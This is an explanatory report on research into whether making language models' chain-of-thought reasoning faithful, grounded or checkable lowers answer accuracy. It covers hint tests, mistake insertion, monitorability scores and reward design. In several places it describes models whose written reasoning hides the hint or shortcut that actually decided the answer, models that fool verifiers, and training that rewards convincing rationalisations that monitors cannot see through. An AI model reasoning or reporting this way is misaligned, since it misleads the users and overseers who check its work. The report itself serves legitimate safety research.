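# Does enforcing faithful reasoning cost accuracy? The evidence on grounded, checkable reasoning and final answers

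## What faithful, grounded and checkable reasoning mean, and how each is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write out their reasoning before answering a question. Writing this text, called the chain of thought, tends to improve accuracy on problems that take several steps. Because it reads like an explanation, people also use it to check answers and watch for misbehaviour. But the explanation is not guaranteed to be true. It can leave out what determined the answer, or cite facts that are not in the supplied document. Developers have tried to prevent this with prompts, with programs that execute or check the reasoning, and with training that rewards better reasoning. In this report, enforcement means any of these methods.

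A model can give a correct answer that its own reasoning doesn't support. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to pick a good strategy for improving health, and supplied the fact that rest has a positive impact on health. The model correctly chose "a spa trip", but its chain of thought argued that spas mostly offer beauty services or stress relief, which might not count as better health given the stated fact. Scoring only the chosen option would miss this flaw. After Sun and colleagues trained the model to be more faithful, it chose the same option and linked it to the fact about rest.

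In that case, the better reasoning did not reduce accuracy. In general, when developers rule out reasoning that misreports the source or how the model reached its answer, the share of correct final answers could fall, stay the same or rise.

Final-answer accuracy is the share of all questions whose final answer is correct, regardless of how the model reached it. Suppose a system declines 20 of 100 questions because it cannot support an answer, and gets 72 of the other 80 right. Its final-answer accuracy is 72%, although it is right 90% of the time when it answers. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 80%. Published figures do not always use the same denominator. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) computed accuracy only over replies that contained a readable answer, which excluded as many as 58 of 498 questions for a single model.

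### Five properties that can come apart

Suppose a user gives a model a lease with a monthly rent of $900 and a deposit of two months' rent, and asks how much the deposit is. The prompt also contains a note giving the answer as $1,800. The model replies "$1,800".

Process faithfulness means that the chain of thought reflects what determined the answer. If the model copied $1,800 from the note and then wrote "two months at $900 makes $1,800", its chain of thought is unfaithful, even though every statement in it is true. If it had written "the note gives $1,800, so that is my answer", the chain would be faithful, but the tenant would learn nothing about the lease from it.

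A step is grounded if the supplied document, image or data supports it, or if it follows validly from what they support. The multiplication is grounded, but the sentence "clause 7 sets the deposit at $1,800" is ungrounded if the lease has no clause 7, even if the model relied on a clause it had made up.

Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow the reasoning and spot errors in it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score it from 0 to 4. Gibberish and text in a different language from the prompt get 0, and a chain that is easy to follow throughout gets 4. The score does not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a confused chain that wanders down wrong paths can still get 4. They separately grade whether the chain contains every step a reader would need, which they call "coverage". This is different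 from coverage in the sense of the share of questions a system answers. They grade only chains that end in a correct answer, so their scores alone cannot show whether a gain in legibility lowered accuracy.

Readable steps can also mislead, because a step can be easy to read and still be invalid. MATS, a research programme in AI alignment, lists work on "illogical shortcuts", where a model uses subtly invalid steps to make a speculative answer to a hard maths problem look proven. Legibility helps a reader catch such steps.

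Checkability is stricter. It requires that a human or machine verifier accept correct solutions and that nobody can get it to accept wrong ones. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) splits this into two conditions. Here π(x) is the solution that a model π gives to problem x, and v is the verifier's verdict, 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject".

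- Completeness: for every x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every x and every model π′ of the same family, if π′(x) is wrong, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

The second condition covers models whose whole purpose is to fool the verifier. Neural networks will not meet either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues settle for a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and withstands a limited set of attacks. How the model arrived at its solution plays no part in the definition. The lease multiplication passes any competent check whether or not the model copied the note. (Kirchner and colleagues use the word "legibility" for solutions that a reader can verify, which puts their usage closer to checkability than to the 0-to-4 scale of Emmons and colleagues.)

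Monitorability is how well a separate observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. Emmons and colleagues favour it because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly. Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed three kinds of test for it in *Monitoring Monitorability*, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies them to a newer type of model. In an intervention test, researchers alter the input, see whether the behaviour changes, and check whether a monitor can infer the change from the chain. In a process test, the problems can only be solved using a known step, such as a named theorem, and the monitor has to find that step. In an outcome-property test, researchers know by design that the output has a certain property, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model's decision used it.

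*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that the score is the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity. A monitor that catches 90% of the real cases and correctly clears 80% of the others scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything has a specificity of zero, so it scores zero. A chain can do well on this measure without being fully faithful. If the model mentions the note about the deposit, a monitor can tell that the note may have affected the answer, even if the model then wrongly attributes the answer to the multiplication.

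### Testing what determined the answer

The hint test adds a hint to the prompt and, if the answer changes, checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tried six types of hint on two reasoning models. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

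Young ran a larger version on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question without a hint, then answered it again with a hint added, such as a line about a Stanford professor who believes the answer is C, or a data tag that appears to hold the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model changed its answer to the hinted option. For those cases alone, a judge read the chain of thought and decided whether it acknowledged the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influential hints that were acknowledged.

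The five hints that consisted of added text produced 10,276 influential cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, 7,161 of the chains (69.7%) acknowledged the hint. A second classifier, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models, counted 8,485 (82.6%). For the professor hint, the two rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. The keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Sonnet's task was to judge whether the answer depended on the hint, which probably explains much of the gap. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's Sonnet judge, nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A faithfulness rate from a hint test is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hints and the judge's instructions.

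Which text the judge reads also matters. In a rough keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but in only about 28.6% of the replies users would see.

Young's hints all pointed to a wrong option, so they do not test for hidden shortcuts that lead to correct answers. These shortcuts matter most for accuracy, because a model that stops using one might no longer reach the correct answer. Young cites Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1, on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave the same way, tests with misleading hints underestimate how common hidden influence is among correct answers.

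Other tests alter the chain of thought itself. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports several. The researchers used a 175-billion-parameter model, collected 100 chains for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, and split the chains into sentences. For the early-answering test, they cut each chain off before the first sentence and after each later one, made the model answer from what remained, and counted how often that answer matched the one given after the full chain. If a single sentence already yields the final answer every time, the later sentences probably did not determine it, and Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning post-hoc.

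The mistake-insertion test replaces one sentence of the model's reasoning with a wrong version and lets the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original reasoning multiplied the two figures and reached 7.2%, the correct option. When 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and settled on 4.67%. The mistake changed the answer, which suggests that the model was not ignoring its written steps.

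The area over the curve summarizes either test as one number, and a larger area means that the answer depended more on the written steps. For example, in chains of four sentences, a mistake might leave the answer unchanged in 40% of cases when it is in the first sentence, 50% in the second, 60% in the third and 70% in the fourth. Plotting those percentages against the position of the mistake and joining the points gives a curve with an average height of 0.55. With both axes scaled to run from 0 to 1, the area above it is 0.45. If the answer stayed the same 98% of the time wherever the mistake fell, the area would be 0.02. Lanham and colleagues calculate the area separately for each chain length and take a weighted average. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, they got 0.52 for inserted mistakes and 0.44 for early answering. On ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, they got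 0.07 and 0.02. The result also varies with model size, so these values from 2023 illustrate the method but are weak evidence about current systems.

A small area does not prove that a chain is unfaithful. A model might settle on an answer to an easy question immediately and still describe its reasons accurately, and Lanham and colleagues say that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. The procedure is also somewhat noisy. They estimate that at least 80% of the inserted sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to 20% may not have. They also had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning and check the test against it.

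*Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), by Tutek and colleagues, raises the further objection that deleting a sentence from the text does not delete the knowledge from the model, which may fill the gap. On this view, edits to the text measure contextual faithfulness, or how consistently the answer follows the written reasoning. To measure parametric faithfulness instead, researchers alter the model's parameters until it loses the knowledge behind one step, then check whether the answer changes. In the graded version that Sun and colleagues use, a chain scores 0.4 if the answer changes for two of its five steps. The method is slow, and *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports about 25 minutes per example for a model with eight billion parameters. The method also works poorly for arithmetic, because a model that unlearns a number or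 a plus sign may get unrelated sums wrong.

### Judging the steps

People or models can instead read a chain and judge whether it is faithful. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The experts first worked alone, then discussed doubtful and disputed cases, and finally checked each other's labels and discarded any chains they still disagreed on. Their agreement ranged from 81.0 to 97.2 across subjects on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and here has a maximum of 100. These figures overstate the method's reliability because they were calculated after the discussion and discards.

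A chain of reasoning can contain a wrong step and still be faithful. The experts judged 189 chains faithful even though they ended in a wrong answer, because the chains seemed to show openly how the model had gone wrong. Model judges have trouble with this distinction. Shen and colleagues compared a judge that checks each step for errors with one that assesses the faithfulness of the whole chain. The whole-chain judge matched the experts better in 14 of 16 comparisons. On biology questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, its F1 score was 79.2, compared with 69.2 for the step-by-step judge (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect). On chains from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored only 41.6 to 54.7. The mistake-insertion test was even more erratic at detecting individual unfaithful chains, with scores from 15.4 to 66.7.

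Shen and colleagues think readers can judge faithfulness, because unfaithful reasoning tends to leave visible traces such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. Sun and colleagues decided against human evaluation, arguing that people cannot see the computation they would have to compare the text with. This objection is strong for process faithfulness, because a fluent chain that omits a hint the model used may leave no visible trace. It is much weaker for grounding. A judge who has both the lease and the sentence about clause 7 has everything needed to decide whether the lease supports the sentence, and can go wrong only by misreading them.

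### "More faithful" by which measure?

If all these tests measured the same thing, training a model to do better on one would improve its results on the others. Sun and colleagues tried this with three open models of four to eight billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled several chains per question, scored them with one measure, and trained the model on the best-scoring chains. In some runs they also used the worst-scoring chains as a contrast. They then applied the remaining measures. Besides early answering and mistake insertion, they used a filler test, which replaces the chain with dots, and a paraphrasing test, which rewords the start of the chain, after which the answer should stay the same.

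Training on one of these four text-editing measures improved another in 96 of 144 combinations, and had no effect or made the other worse in the rest. The clearest conflict was between mistake insertion and paraphrasing, where training on mistake insertion lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. For Llama 3.1 8B on school science questions, the mistake-insertion score rose from 0.097 to 0.191, while the paraphrasing score, where zero is ideal, fell from −0.022 to −0.038. Sun and colleagues suggest this happens because mistake insertion rewards a model for changing its answer when the text changes, while paraphrasing rewards it for keeping its answer when only the wording changes. A model that becomes more sensitive to its own text in general will therefore do better on the first test and worse on the second.

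Training on the parametric measure carried over more dependably, improving the contextual measures in 47 of 55 cases. Training on contextual measures improved the parametric measure about as often, in 40 of 48 cases, but the size of the gain varied widely. On average, training on some contextual measures gave more than four-fifths of the improvement that direct parametric training gave, while training on others gave less than a quarter. In a much smaller test, with one model and one dataset, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* also found that its own measure of faithfulness correlated only weakly to moderately with existing ones, at about 0.10 to 0.30. So when a developer reports that a method made reasoning more faithful without reducing accuracy, the claim may hold only for the measure the developer used.

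### How training rewards an answer

Researchers often use reinforcement learning to enforce faithful, grounded or checkable reasoning. The model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the quality of the individual steps.

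Many of the experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm calculates an "advantage" for each by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The advantage determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. If the model writes one correct answer and three wrong ones, with rewards of 1 and 0 respectively, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer then gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four answers are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *VeriGate* (2026) identifies this as a weakness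 of outcome rewards on hard problems, where most attempts earn the same score.

An outcome reward applies the same advantage to the whole chain of thought, so a correct answer based on an invented clause gets the same +1.73 as one based on a careful reading. *STRIDE* (2026) notes that GRPO can reward spurious reasoning in this way. A process reward can distinguish the two because it also scores the steps. To measure the effect on accuracy, researchers need a correctness-only baseline, which is the same model trained on the same data with only an outcome reward. Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy a model loses relative to that baseline when it is also trained to produce solutions that others can check.

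## Why enforcement could lower accuracy, and why it could raise it

A rule that only limits how a model may reason cannot improve the best accuracy the model could reach, because the model could have followed the rule anyway. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, state this formally for classifiers, which are models that assign a label to an input. Let H be the set of classifiers that training could produce, F the subset that people can interpret, and R(h) the error rate of classifier h on new cases. Then

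min{R(h) : h in H} ≤ min{R(h) : h in F}.

For a language model, H would contain every possible setting of its parameters, and F would contain the settings that produce faithful reasoning. The inequality does not give the size of the gap, which is zero if one of the most accurate models is also in F. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) likewise notes that a trade-off arises only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

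The inequality also assumes that the checked and unchecked systems have the same resources. A checker that sends a bad step back for another attempt gives the system extra information and computing time. The checked system is then no longer a restricted version of the original, and its best accuracy could be higher. The argument does apply when enforcement only restricts the system, as a training penalty on unfaithful text does.

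Adding a second reward can also slow learning. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, two correct but unfaithful and two wrong but faithful, and training gives one point for correctness and one for faithfulness. All four answers score 1, so under GRPO the model learns nothing from them. A reward for correctness alone would have pushed it towards the two correct answers. This may be partly why the correctness reward stagnated when *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) combined it with a faithfulness reward.

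Developers can instead reward only answers that are both correct and faithful. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tested a version of this on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The reward helped keep answers consistent with the reasoning, but the models still came to rely on shortcuts during training. The paper concludes that such rewards cannot ensure both robustness and faithfulness unless the base model can already distinguish valid signals from invalid ones.

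Finally, some correct answers come from computation or shortcuts that the chain of thought doesn't show, and training on outcomes alone does little to prevent this. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that such training can raise accuracy even when the model doesn't use the written reasoning to reach its answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a study of small reasoning models, found that outcome-only training worsened the problem of unfaithful steps in chains that ended in correct answers. If enforcement blocks a shortcut, the model keeps the correct answer only if it can also solve the question in a way it can write down.

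### Why a restricted model can still end up more accurate

Training rarely finds the best possible model, so the inequality does not determine which trained model will be more accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues divide a trained model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set, and estimation error is how much worse the trained model is than the best one. A restriction can never lower approximation error, but it can lower estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer models that fit the training examples by luck. If a restriction adds 2 percentage points of approximation error and removes 5 points of estimation error, the trained model becomes 3 points more accurate. With abundant training data, estimation error is already small, so a restriction has less of it to remove.

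A restriction can also make a good model harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of readable rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always learn an accurate rule in this form, even when one exists. Learning becomes feasible if the algorithm is allowed to rewrite the rule as one long list of conditions, but people may find the list too long to interpret.

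Their analysis treats interpretability as a yes-or-no property of a whole classifier. A language model can reason faithfully on one question and unfaithfully on the next, so the analysis is only a rough guide to how enforcement will affect accuracy.

Enforcement might bring training closer to the best model by providing feedback on each step. Emadi (2026) argues in *The Critical Horizon* that the final outcome of a long process carries very little information about the early steps, because each later step blurs the difference between a good start and a bad one. In one example, a chip factory tests 10,000 finished wafers. Suppose the evidence that a stage went wrong has an initial strength of 0.2 and each later stage preserves 85% of it. The evidence remains usable for about 47 stages, until 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.85^d falls to 1, where d is the number of stages. A 50-stage process therefore needs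 at least one inspection along the way. If each stage preserves 90%, the limit rises to 72 stages, and final testing is enough for the same process.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, are more optimistic about outcome feedback. Their method estimates a reward for each step so that a chain's rewards add up to its known total, then trains on those estimates as if someone had labelled the steps. The error bound grows with the number of steps to the power 3/2 and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. By this bound, chains ten times as long could need 1,000 times as many examples for the same error, far fewer than if the requirement grew exponentially.

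The result holds if the training data adequately covers the steps that a good model would take. Emadi's setting violates this condition, because the mismatch between the data and good behaviour grows exponentially with the length of the process. Jia and colleagues also define success as the sum of the rewards for individual steps, while Emadi requires every step to be correct. Jia and colleagues attribute any observed advantage of step-level feedback to the limitations of current algorithms. If they are right, better algorithms could remove that advantage, but developers using current ones may still benefit from it.

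Scoring each step will help only if the scores are good. *VeriGate* points out that these scores usually come from a learned model, which can be biased or gamed, whereas a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to game. How a developer combines the scores also matters. In Emadi's example, a model gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time. On average it gets 99 steps right, but the chance that the whole chain is correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A reward that adds up the correct steps gives almost full marks to a chain with one fatal mistake.

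Checking can also help without training, by catching a wrong step before it affects the answer. When the checker makes the model try again, accuracy rises if the retries fix more answers than they spoil.

### Counting the answers lost and repaired

This table sorts a model's answers to 100 questions by whether the final answer is correct and whether the reasoning is faithful. The numbers are invented for illustration.

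| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Wrong | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Suppose enforcement leaves the 60 faithful answers unchanged. Of the 25 correct but unfaithful answers, 5 become wrong because the model relied on a shortcut and cannot solve those questions without it. Of the 15 wrong and unfaithful answers, 6 become correct because the model now works through the steps properly. Accuracy rises from 75% to 76%, even though 11 answers have changed between right and wrong.

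With these starting numbers, accuracy falls unless the repair rate is at least 25/15, or about 1.7, times the loss rate. A stronger model may have fewer wrong answers to repair. If it starts with 60 correct and faithful answers, 30 correct but unfaithful, 5 wrong but faithful, and 5 wrong and unfaithful, then at the same rates it loses 6 correct answers and repairs 2 wrong ones, and accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. The same method could therefore raise a weak model's accuracy and lower a strong one's.

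If the system instead declined to answer whenever its reasoning was unfaithful, it would answer 60 questions in the original example and get 50 right. Counting the 40 unanswered questions as wrong, its final-answer accuracy would drop from 75% to 50%.

Making the reasoning more faithful cannot fix the 10 wrong but faithful answers, because the chain already shows how the model went wrong. A check on grounding or arithmetic might fix them.

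### The older dispute over interpretable models

Machine learning researchers argued about this kind of trade-off before language models wrote chains of thought. DARPA, the US defence research agency, published a chart in which more accurate types of model were harder to explain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objected that the chart was not based on data and had no units on its axes. She called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict.

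Rudin's claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a defendant's age and criminal record. She cites a model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, that predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that uses more than 130 factors. In a project she worked on to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and correcting these improved performance significantly. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes applications might require a complete black box, though she had not come across one.

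Other evidence suggests that the trade-off is often small. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, beat the main transparent model by an average of less than 5% in accuracy. The review also cites a study of real-world policy problems that found no direct trade-off.

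Concept bottleneck models are a closer parallel to chains of thought, because they must produce intermediate facts and then base their answer on them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using concepts such as bone spurs, and to identify bird species using concepts such as wing colour. A standard model predicted the answer directly from the image. In the "sequential" version, the researchers first trained one part to recognise concepts, then a second part to predict the answer from them. In the "joint" version, they trained both parts together, so the concept scores could change to help predict the answer.

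On the x-rays, both bottleneck versions had an average error (root mean square) of 0.418 on a four-level scale, slightly better than the standard model's 0.441. The sequential version also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard model. On the birds, the standard model misidentified 17.5% of the photos, the joint version 19.9% and the sequential version 24.3%. When Koh and colleagues changed the backgrounds so that each species appeared in different surroundings at test time, the joint version misidentified 48.2% and the standard model 62.7%, because the concepts had made the joint version less dependent on the background.

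Koh and colleagues also analysed a simplified linear case, which helps explain how a bottleneck can improve accuracy by reducing estimation error. The bottleneck helps most when there are far fewer concepts than input variables and the concept labels contain less noise than the answers. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input variables and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the answers, their formula limits the bottleneck model's excess error to about a tenth of the standard model's when training data is plentiful.

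The small loss on the birds is harder to interpret. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the concepts that human annotators had marked for each photo in the same dataset. The best classifier identified only 37.5% of the birds correctly, while a joint bottleneck model reached 72.6%. The researchers do not treat 37.5% as a strict ceiling, because only one person annotated each photo and the annotations contain mistakes. Even so, much of the bottleneck model's accuracy probably comes from information that the concepts are not supposed to carry.

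One cause is that Koh and colleagues gave every photo of a bird species the same concept labels, including features that were not visible in some of the photos. A model can therefore recognise the species from other cues and then give the concepts that usually go with it. To limit this, Saralajew and colleagues based each concept score on a small patch of the image. The species accuracy recoverable from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Part of the drop may come from patches that are too small to show a shape or pattern, since the models also became less accurate at recognising concepts. Training the concepts and the species together raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The bird results therefore do not establish that a strict bottleneck has little effect on accuracy. The x-ray result does not have the same labelling problem, because its concept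 labels describe individual x-rays and doctors use the same concepts to assign the grade.

A faithfulness reward can also fail to make a language model's reasoning more faithful. In *Why2Speak* (2026), the reward depended on how much the model's decisions changed when researchers altered its reasoning. Training with this reward left both performance and faithfulness almost unchanged. This may be because the model could earn the reward by relying on the presence of reasoning text, regardless of its content. Results also varied more between repeated runs with the accuracy reward than between the accuracy and faithfulness rewards.

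### When a reward on the reasoning conflicts with a reward on the answer

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) propose a way to predict whether rewarding a model's chain of thought will make that reasoning less useful for monitoring. They compare this reward, which depends only on the reasoning text, with the output reward, which depends on the outcome. The two are aligned if writing high-scoring text requires computation that also improves the output, as when sound reasoning steps are rewarded. They are orthogonal if the model can write high-scoring text that also accurately describes the computation it needs. For example, a reward for writing in capital letters would do no harm, because the model can describe any computation in capitals. The rewards conflict if no high-scoring text can describe the computation the model needs to earn the output reward.

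The researchers tested these predictions on a coding task and a task that required the model to track coin flips. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were aligned or orthogonal. On the coin-flip task, for instance, a length penalty conflicted with the output reward because it led the model to abbreviate its reasoning until a reader could no longer follow it clearly. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no damage. The framework assumes that the chain of thought is transparent before training starts.

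These experiments measured monitorability, but the framework also suggests effects on accuracy. Aligned rewards should maintain or improve it, and orthogonal rewards should have little effect. If the rewards conflict, accuracy can fall, or it can hold while the written reasoning no longer describes how the model reached its answers. In the second case the enforcement has failed, and a judge that reads only the text may not detect the failure. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, warns that training can then reward fluent, confident rationalisations.

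Two rewards can also conflict on some questions and not on others. Suppose a judge penalises any chain of thought that relies on the note in the lease example. A model that can find the rent and multiply it by two can satisfy the judge honestly and still answer $1,800. If the page with the rent is missing, the note is the only source for the answer, and no honest chain that leads to $1,800 will score well. A judge that accepted "the note gives $1,800" would avoid the conflict, but the model would get no extra reward for reading the lease.

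## How faithfulness and accuracy vary when nothing is enforced

The simplest evidence comes from models that nobody has tried to make more faithful. Researchers run several models on several tasks and measure how faithfulness and accuracy vary together.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested a series of chat models with up to 175 billion parameters. To save computing time, they used a simplified version of early answering, which counted how often a model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. They took a higher match rate as a sign of lower faithfulness.

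The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of eight multiple-choice tasks, and more often than any of the smaller models on six of the eight. Measured faithfulness therefore rose with size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the smallest models could not yet use a chain of thought, since reasoning improved their accuracy little or not at all, and that the largest could often answer correctly without one.

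They checked this with sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Larger models changed their answers less often, and a model of any given size changed its answers less often on easier sums. They concluded that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a model that is less capable than the best available, especially for easy tasks. If so, those people give up some accuracy when they choose the model.

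For the largest model alone, the link between depending on reasoning and gaining accuracy from it was less consistent. Reasoning raised its accuracy on the algebra problems in AQuA from 28% to 43%, and its answers also depended most on the written steps there. Its answers depended second most on the steps in LogiQA, a set of logic questions from Chinese civil service exams, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only one percentage point. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a text, reasoning lowered accuracy from 71% to 66%, even though the answers depended on the steps more than they did on several tasks where reasoning helped.

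Lanham and colleagues also replaced the chains with rows of dots, which gave the model extra computing time but no content, and accuracy did not improve. Rewording the chains left accuracy almost unchanged. For this model, the benefit of reasoning therefore seems to have come from the content of the text. This is mildly encouraging for enforcement, because a rule could forbid misleading text without removing the content that helps.

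### A measure that partly tracks accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size experiment with three families of open models. The Pythia DPO family showed a similar rise and fall, but with the turning point at 1 billion parameters. In the Llama 2 family, the decline had apparently begun below 7 billion parameters, the size of the smallest model.

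Bentham and colleagues then found a problem with the measure. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, the smallest Pythia model gave the same answer with and without reasoning 99.6% of the time. By the original measure, its reasoning was almost completely unfaithful. But its accuracy was 24%, about what guessing would achieve, and it mostly favoured one letter. This preference was so strong that the model scored 100% without reasoning on the published version of TruthfulQA, which always lists the correct answer as option A. When they shuffled the options, it scored 26%.

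Their correction measures the habit and divides by it. They ask each question twice without reasoning, the second time with the options in a different order, and count how often the model picks the same letter. The corrected score is

(share of questions with the same letter with and without reasoning) ÷ (share with the same letter after shuffling).

A higher score means less faithful reasoning. The following invented figures are for questions with four options.

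| Model | Same letter with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1.0 |
| Usually knows the answer | 90% | 25% | 3.6 |

The third model still picks the correct answer when it moves to a new position, so it picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time. The correction gives both models that know nothing a score of 1.0, whereas the uncorrected measure would rate one of them four times as unfaithful as the other.

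After the correction, the smallest Pythia models no longer looked unusually unfaithful, and scores across the family rose and fell much less. Larger Llama 2 models still looked less faithful. However, the corrected score closely followed accuracy, which accounted for 74% of its variation, compared with 2.5% for the uncorrected score.

Part of this is arithmetic, because high accuracy both with and without reasoning leaves little room for the answers to differ. If a model is right on 90% of questions either way, the two sets of mistakes can cover at most 20% of the questions, so the answers must match on at least 80%, whatever the reasoning is like. The largest Llama 2 model was right on 92.4% of the easier ARC questions without reasoning and 91.8% with it, and its answers matched on 91.9%.

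Bentham and colleagues advise against using this match rate to judge faithfulness. They could not test the private models that Lanham and colleagues used, so it is unclear whether a preference for certain letters caused the rise up to 13 billion parameters. The fall beyond that size is easier to explain without assuming that the reasoning became less faithful, because a model that can already produce the answer needs its written reasoning less.

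### When the written reasoning constrains the answer

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how this need varies with difficulty. Using a version of the mistake-insertion test, they corrupted one step in reasoning chains that had at least three steps and had led to a correct answer. The model could ignore the corrupted step, notice and fix it, or follow it to a wrong answer. A higher rate of wrong answers indicated that the text constrained the answer more tightly.

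The test problems came from GSM8K (grade-school maths), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). Each cell below shows the model's normal accuracy, followed by how often a corrupted step led to a wrong answer.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5% / 3.9% | 74.8% / 22.3% | 57.9% / 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% / 12.4% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 40.1% / 65.5% |
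| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 38.5% / 5.1% | 52.4% / 2.7% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed the corrupted step more often on tasks they found harder. The DeepSeek model, trained specifically for reasoning, rarely followed the corrupted step and did not fit the pattern. Jia and Mu think its training taught it to check its own work, but they kept only its longer chains, which may have changed the mix of questions.

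The first comparison was flawed because the maths problems contained altered numbers while the other tasks contained false statements. When Jia and Mu put false statements into the maths problems, Gemma still went wrong only 6.5% of the time. When they altered numbers in a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, it went wrong 64.5% of the time. The rate also varied widely among MMLU subjects that share the same format, from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

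The size of the gap between tasks is less certain than its direction. Two people reviewed 500 of Gemma's continuations and found that the automatic scoring had marked some correct BIG-Bench Hard answers as wrong. In the randomly chosen part of that sample, they counted errors in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic scoring. They found errors in 15% of the MMLU cases and 0% of the GSM8K cases, so the order of the tasks stayed the same.

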